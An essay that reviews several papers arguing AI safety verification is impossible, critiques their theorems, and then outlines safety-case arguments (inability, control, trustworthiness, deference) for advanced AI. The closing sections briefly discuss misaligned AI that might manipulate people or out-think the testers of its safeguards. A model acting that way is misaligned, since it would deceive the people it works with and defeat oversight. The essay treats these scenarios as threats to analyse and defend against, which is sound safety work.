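Several papers from 2026 argue that certifying AI safety is impossible in principle. Their theorems usually concern a verifier that must give the right answer for every system in a very broad class. A developer has the easier task of building one system that a verifier can certify.

Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

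The argument assumes that the class of systems includes very expressive networks and that alignment depends on behaviour over the whole range of inputs. More precisely, it assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on that set, although only one is aligned.

Part of Agarwal's argument relies on the NP-completeness of verification. For architectures that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Agarwal notes that this stronger result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all, but there are far too many to try in practice.

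Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs and so cannot rule out bad behaviour on other inputs. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that never tries an input between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06.

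But a verifier that can read the weights would look at θ directly. The theorem therefore limits verifiers that only query a system, and most certificates for neural networks rely on more than queries. LipNeXt's certificate covers infinitely many images after one forward pass because the verifier also uses a bound calculated from the weights.

Agarwal's own experiment shows the difference. It used IBP to try to prove that the output of a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons stayed above 0.5 throughout a square region. IBP succeeded on boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region, each containing infinitely many inputs, but gave no answer for boxes covering 64 per cent or more. The bounds may have been too loose, or the property may have been false in part of the region, but Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529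 pieces on which the network is linear, so an exact verifier could determine almost at once whether the property holds.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) derives a limit on verification from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A long random string, for example, has high complexity. Hasan assumes that a substantial share of all possible records of an AI system's inputs and outputs comply with its policy, so some compliant records must be very complex. The theorem states that for any fixed proof system, there is a complexity threshold such that the system cannot prove that any record both complies with the policy and exceeds the threshold.

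The hard part is proving that a record is complex, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown to be impossible beyond a certain level of complexity. Compliance can still be easy to prove. Suppose a car's policy is never to choose a speed above 50, and its record contains a million random bits of sensor data and a chosen speed of 30. The record is extremely complex, but the proof of compliance only has to show that 30 is less than 50. For any policy that a program can check in finite time, the steps of a successful check can serve as a proof. So Hasan's broader conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify all complex compliant records, doesn't follow from the theorem. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is similar to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

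*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is more relevant to agents that write and run code. It considers a gatekeeper that reads each program before it runs and must decide whether the program will ever perform a forbidden action. If the programs can carry out any computation and have unlimited time and memory, as the paper assumes, no system of checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

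One of his examples is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program performs the forbidden action only if it finds a counterexample, so the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as safe.

A time limit makes every such question decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so in the worst case it is no quicker than running the program. Pérez-Acle concludes from simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the problem is "adversarial rather than typical", so such cases may be rare outside deliberate attacks. He also shows that a gatekeeper can be useful if it doesn't have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.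 For example, it might accept only programs built from approved templates.

Containment verification avoids the theorem in another way. The framework can block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program ever will. This works for prohibitions, but it can't ensure that a program eventually gives an answer, which is one of the requirements Pérez-Acle considers.

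*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats an AI system as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and argues that no procedure can certify every highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably. Worst-case results like these do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges.

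*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but that developers can build systems from operations already proven to be aligned. The paper proposes that the architecture should guarantee alignment, so that nobody has to verify it afterwards. This would still require a definition of alignment precise enough to use in a proof.

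### What safety cases use instead

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them. Clymer and colleagues adapt the method to advanced AI and describe four main types of argument:

| Argument | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | It fails relevant test tasks, even after training on them |
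| Control | It cannot cause one with the safeguards in place | Testers fail to defeat the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in reliable tests, with reasons to expect the same in use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | Evidence that the advisers are trustworthy and at least as reliable as human experts |

None of these arguments requires a robustness certificate. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability and then on control, because tests that are already possible can provide evidence for both. A developer might aim to show, for example, that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment is below 0.1 per cent. This claim covers the whole system in use, including its monitoring and the people who run it.

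A certificate could still support one part of a control argument. For example, a developer could cite the certificate for Chen and colleagues' smoothed detector as evidence that the detector still flags harmful requests that have been slightly changed. A proof about the agent's framework would probably contribute more, because it covers every action the model can request through the verified interface.

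*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which proposes a safety-case framework for AI systems that might manipulate people, predicts that inability and control arguments will both fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Inability arguments fail once a model has the dangerous capability. Control arguments become hard to justify when the model is about as skilled as the experts testing its safeguards, because it may find a strategy they missed. Developers would then have to show that the model is trustworthy.

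Clymer and colleagues treat formal certification as a possible trustworthiness argument, and rate its potential strength as high but its current practicality as weak. They also consider it highly scalable because a valid proof doesn't clearly depend on how capable the model is, but that rating doesn't cover the size of the network.
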